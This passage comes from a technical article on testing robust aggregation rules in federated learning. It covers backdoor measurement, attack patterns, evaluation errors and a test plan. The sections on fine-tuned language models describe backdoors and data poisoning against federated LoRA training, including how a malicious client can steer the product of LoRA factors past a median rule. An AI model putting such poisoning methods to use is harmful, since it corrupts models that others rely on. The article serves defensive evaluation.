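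FedLAW, the method that learns clients' weights, also performs best in its own paper's comparisons. Parsa and colleagues tested it under five attacks on two datasets, and report that its advantage was clearest when there were many attackers and clients' data differed greatly. One test used 200 clients, with 40 per cent sending reversed gradients, and five repeat runs. FedLAW needs two exchanges per round, so a comparison by rounds alone would favour it. Parsa and colleagues therefore also compared methods after equal numbers of exchanges, and report that FedLAW was still more accurate. Any method with extra communication needs the same correction, including the geometric median under secure aggregation.

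*Cross-Attack Robust Aggregation for Federated Learning* (2026) similarly describes its rule, FedTether, as the only method in its comparison to withstand every attack tested. These claims can all be true at once, because each paper chose its own attacks, data and competitors. Independent comparisons such as Malkani's audit are stronger evidence. His recommendation of centered clipping seems to conflict with the method's 9.8 per cent result above, but he tested only one or two attackers, simple models and a weaker form of inner product manipulation. His advice therefore applies to federations like his, not to 20 clients with neural networks.

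### Backdoors

Overall accuracy can't show whether a rule stops backdoors. If a trigger, such as a small sticker in a photograph, appears in one test image in 1,000, a backdoor that works every time lowers accuracy by at most 0.1 percentage points. That is less than the usual difference between training runs with different random seeds. If the test data contain no triggers, the backdoor may not lower accuracy at all.

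The tester needs a second measure, the attack success rate. This is the share of inputs containing the trigger for which the model gives the attacker's chosen answer, excluding inputs for which that answer is correct. The tester has to add the triggers, because ordinary test data rarely contain them.

*Physics-Attested Federated Learning* (2026) found the same problem in models that detect attacks on a water-treatment plant. Over 20 seeds, poisoned updates barely changed the overall detection scores but lowered the detection rate for the particular attacks the poisoner wanted to hide. The paper also recorded how many malicious updates each rule accepted. Krum accepted none, so poisoning did not cause its model's lower detection rate on those attacks. The likely cause is that Krum discards almost every honest update. Without the record of accepted updates, a tester would have blamed the attacker.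 The paper's average damage covers only seeds in which the attack did at least one point of damage, so a typical run may have lost less.

Backdoor studies have been hard to compare because they use different set-ups. *BackFed* (Dao, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) lists three patterns of attack. In a single-shot attack, the malicious clients take part in one round and multiply their updates to overwrite the global model. In a fixed-frequency attack, a malicious client takes part every few rounds. In a multi-shot attack, malicious clients take part repeatedly over a period. Clipping should work well against single-shot attacks, because it removes the multiplication, but much less well against multi-shot attacks, which can succeed with updates of normal length. Tests that use only single-shot attacks therefore give an operator little evidence of how well clipping will work in a long-running federation.

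Some published results also depend on programming errors. Dao and colleagues found that most attack code adds the trigger after normalisation (the rescaling of pixel values before training), but a real attacker has to change the image itself. The code for one attack, A3FL, allowed pixel values that no real image could have, and the attack became much less effective once they fixed this. Another attack, Neurotoxin, used the same data to plant the backdoor and to measure its success.

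Their own protocol avoids these problems and is a reasonable model for an operator's test. For small photographs, it has 100 clients, of which the attacker controls ten, and the server samples ten per round:

1. Train the model without an attack until it has converged.
2. For 300 rounds, have every malicious client that the server happens to sample poison 20 of the 64 examples in each training batch.
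3. Stop the attack, train for another 300 rounds and check whether the backdoor lasts.

The later version, published at ICLR in 2026, concludes that attacks and defences both perform worse than their papers suggest. According to *BackFed*, most backdoor attacks require so much extra computation that a server with a strict deadline for replies could exclude them, while some defences severely reduce accuracy. A deadline is easy to impose, but it also excludes honest clients with slow hardware.

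### Fine-tuned language models

Federated training of language models usually starts from an existing model, which clients fine-tune on pairs of instructions and good answers. According to *ProtegoFed* (2026), clients typically send only LoRA modules. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) leaves the original parameters unchanged and adds the product of two narrow matrices, B and A, to some of the model's large ones. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 and a rank of 8, a client sends 65,536 numbers instead of 16.8 million. Sorting, pairwise distances and cryptographic proofs therefore require far less computation than they would for the full model.

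The server aggregates A and B separately, but the model uses their product. In an extreme example where A and B are single numbers, two honest clients send (1, 4) and (4, 1), each a change of 4, and a Byzantine client sends (4, 4), a change of 16. The median is 4 for both A and B, so the model changes by 16. One attacker among three clients has therefore set the result without sending a number outside the honest range. Honest clients start each round from the same A and B, so their factors should differ much less than in this example. But the guarantees for medians and trimmed means apply to the factors, not to their product, so a tester should also measure distances between the products.

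There is little evidence on how well robust rules work in federated fine-tuning of language models. *FedGraph* (2026), which proposes a defence for this setting, describes the effect of backdoors here as underexplored and adapts attacks from centralised training to study it. Dao and colleagues include text tasks in their benchmark, but use models with fewer than 20 million parameters, far smaller than current language models. Results on digits and photographs can't substitute for tests on language models, because a generated answer isn't chosen from a fixed set of classes and a trigger can be an ordinary phrase.

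*ProtegoFed* addresses poisoned examples scattered across many clients' data, a threat that aggregation may not be able to stop. This could happen if clients download the same contaminated instruction dataset. Every update then carries a little of the backdoor and no minority stands out, so no choice of f̂ helps. The paper's defense therefore works on the data instead of the updates. An operator who fine-tunes a language model should ask clients where their examples come from and test the finished model for triggers, whichever aggregation rule the server uses.

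### Whether the attacks are realistic

*Back to the Drawing Board* (2021), by Shejwalkar and co-authors, argued that research had exaggerated the danger to production systems. An attacker who wants to control 20 per cent of a federation of millions of phones has to break into hundreds of thousands of them, so the paper studied much smaller shares, such as 1 per cent. It found that the number of clients per round made no noticeable difference to how well the attacks worked, except when malicious clients sent manipulated updates to a server that used a plain average. Attacks that altered only training data had a negligible effect on cross-silo federations.

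Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild*, support this view with new tests on images, text and tables. Under practical conditions, several attacks lost their effect or lowered the model's normal accuracy enough to give them away. Results varied widely between datasets. They also question attacks that use honest clients' updates, because the attacker would have to wait for the slowest honest client before computing its own update and might then miss the deadline.

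Two of their calculations, however, overstate how hard an attack is. With 100 clients and ten per round, they calculate that an attacker needs 71 compromised clients to have at least four in a round with 99 per cent probability. But an attacker doesn't need four in every round. With ten compromised clients, four or more appear in about eight rounds out of 1,000, and they can send honest updates in the other rounds. They also put the chance of attacking in five successive rounds at 0.001 per cent, but that is the chance for one particular client. With ten compromised clients, the probability that each of five successive rounds includes at least one of them is about 13 per cent.

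Their tests also use FedAvg throughout, so they show how well the attacks work on an undefended server, not how much a robust rule would help. They list 14 platforms, only three of which have a robust rule, as evidence that industry makes little use of defences. That count is too low because the table lists no protection for TensorFlow Federated, which offers clipping and zeroing.

Khan and colleagues, who include Shejwalkar, have since applied the same criticism to defences, arguing that unrealistic tests can make a defence look safe, just as they can make an attack look too strong. In their own experiments, they keep the common share of 20 per cent malicious clients so that the results can be compared with earlier work.

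For phones, the argument from realism is persuasive, and it favours simple rules with a low f̂, but not a plain average. If 1 per cent of phones are Byzantine and the server samples 100 per round, 63 per cent of rounds include at least one Byzantine phone, which is enough to ruin a plain average. More than five appear in only about one round in 1,900. Clipping updates to the median length or using a trimmed mean with f̂ = 5 would cover nearly every round, with a modest loss of accuracy when there is no attack.

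The argument is much weaker for hospitals and banks. A single software fault is enough to make one client in six bad, which is already 17 per cent. The finding about cross-silo data poisoning concerns compromised users whose data lie within a few silos or are spread across all of them, not a hospital whose export program swaps two labels in every record.

### Common errors in evaluation

Khan and colleagues surveyed 50 defence papers from leading venues. About 30 per cent tested only on MNIST, the standard set of handwritten digits, which is so easy to learn that models resist many attacks without any defence. About 40 per cent used only simple attacks. Some papers had clients send a single gradient per round, which made training slower and less accurate than under FedAvg. These choices can make a rule look better than it would be in practice.

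A test can also mislead if every client has similar data. The earlier experiment that varied f̂ showed that this hides most of the accuracy a rule loses when there is no attack. Setting f̂ to the true f is another error, because it gives the rule information that an operator doesn't have. When Wang and colleagues instead set f̂ to the largest possible value, the trimmed mean and Krum did poorly under some attacks, while the truncated-quadratic rule did about as well as before.

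Some tests can't show how much accuracy a defence loses when there is no attack. *Differentially private federated learning with Byzantine-robust aggregation* tests its defences only under attack, and tests only FedAvg without one. The difference between a defence's result and that FedAvg result combines the attacker's damage with the accuracy lost to the defence itself.

Test results can depend heavily on the random seed. Malkani trained the breast-cancer model using FedAvg with no attacker and the learning rate that FLamby recommends, and the model collapsed on the validation data for ten of 20 seeds. Anyone who tried only one seed would have had an even chance of concluding that FedAvg doesn't work there. Even without collapses, five seeds are often too few. If accuracy varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 3 points, the difference between two rules' mean accuracies has a standard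 error of 1.9 points with five independent seeds each, and 0.9 with 20.

Tuning on the test data inflates scores. If ten equally good settings have measured accuracies that vary by chance with a standard deviation of 1 point, the highest-scoring one will look about 1.5 points better than it is. If the tester tunes a new rule this way but takes the older rules' settings from their papers, the new rule gains that advantage over them. Malkani avoided this by choosing learning rates, training lengths and clipping radii on a tenth of the training data.

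The length of training also matters. FedAvg had not finished learning on the heart and skin data after FLamby's default number of rounds. Comparing the rules at that point would have measured which one learns fastest, so the runs were extended until accuracy levelled off.

### A test plan

The following plan suits a federation of about ten institutions, but only the numbers need to change for other sizes.

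1. Set the limits before the first run, for instance a clean cost of at most 2 points overall and 5 points for any one client, and a worst case no more than 10 points below the clean result.
2. Divide public data among ten simulated clients in three ways: evenly, about as unevenly as the real clients' data, and more unevenly still. Keep separate training, validation and test sets.
3. Tune the learning rates and cutoffs on the validation set, with the same effort for every rule, and train until accuracy levels off.
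4. Run the grid below for each candidate rule. Run FedAvg on the same data, attacks and seeds.
5. Rerun the clean cells, and the worst attack in each combination of f̂, f and data, with more seeds. Only then use the test set.
6. Test for backdoors separately, with attackers who take part over many rounds, and measure the attack success rate.

| Setting | Values | Number |
|---|---|---|
| f̂ | 1, 2, 3 | 3 |
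| f | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 | 5 |
| Differences between clients' data | None, expected, extreme | 3 |
| Attack, if f is above 0 | Noise; sign flipping that reverses the mean; label flipping; A Little Is Enough with z = 1; inner product manipulation; mimic; fitted | 7 |

The grid has nine clean cells and 252 with attackers, so three seeds per cell takes 783 runs per rule. Raising the nine clean cells and the 36 worst attacks to 20 seeds adds 765 runs. This is feasible for small models, since Malkani trained more than 54,000 of them. If one run takes hours, the operator can cut the grid to 14 cells by keeping only the intended f̂, setting f to 0, f̂ and f̂ + 1, dropping the extreme data, and testing only label flipping, A Little Is Enough and the fitted attack.

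The results for each f̂ fit in one row per rule and type of data:

| Figure to report | How to calculate it |
|---|---|
| Clean cost | FedAvg's accuracy minus the rule's, with f = 0 and the same seeds |
| Worst case within the limit | The lowest average accuracy over all attacks with f between 1 and f̂, next to the worst single run |
| Failure beyond the limit | The same for f = f̂ + 1 |
| Worst-served client or class | The largest clean cost for any one client, class or patient group |
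| Attack success rate | The share of triggered inputs that get the attacker's answer, during the attack and 300 rounds later |

Adding attacks to the list can only lower the worst case, so two rules are comparable only if they were tested against the same list. The fitted attack is the exception, because the tester has to search for it again for each rule and each f̂. If the worst case looks bad, a leave-out control shows how much of the loss comes from the missing data. If it looks surprisingly good, the tester should log the attackers' updates for a few rounds and check that they aren't just the honest average.
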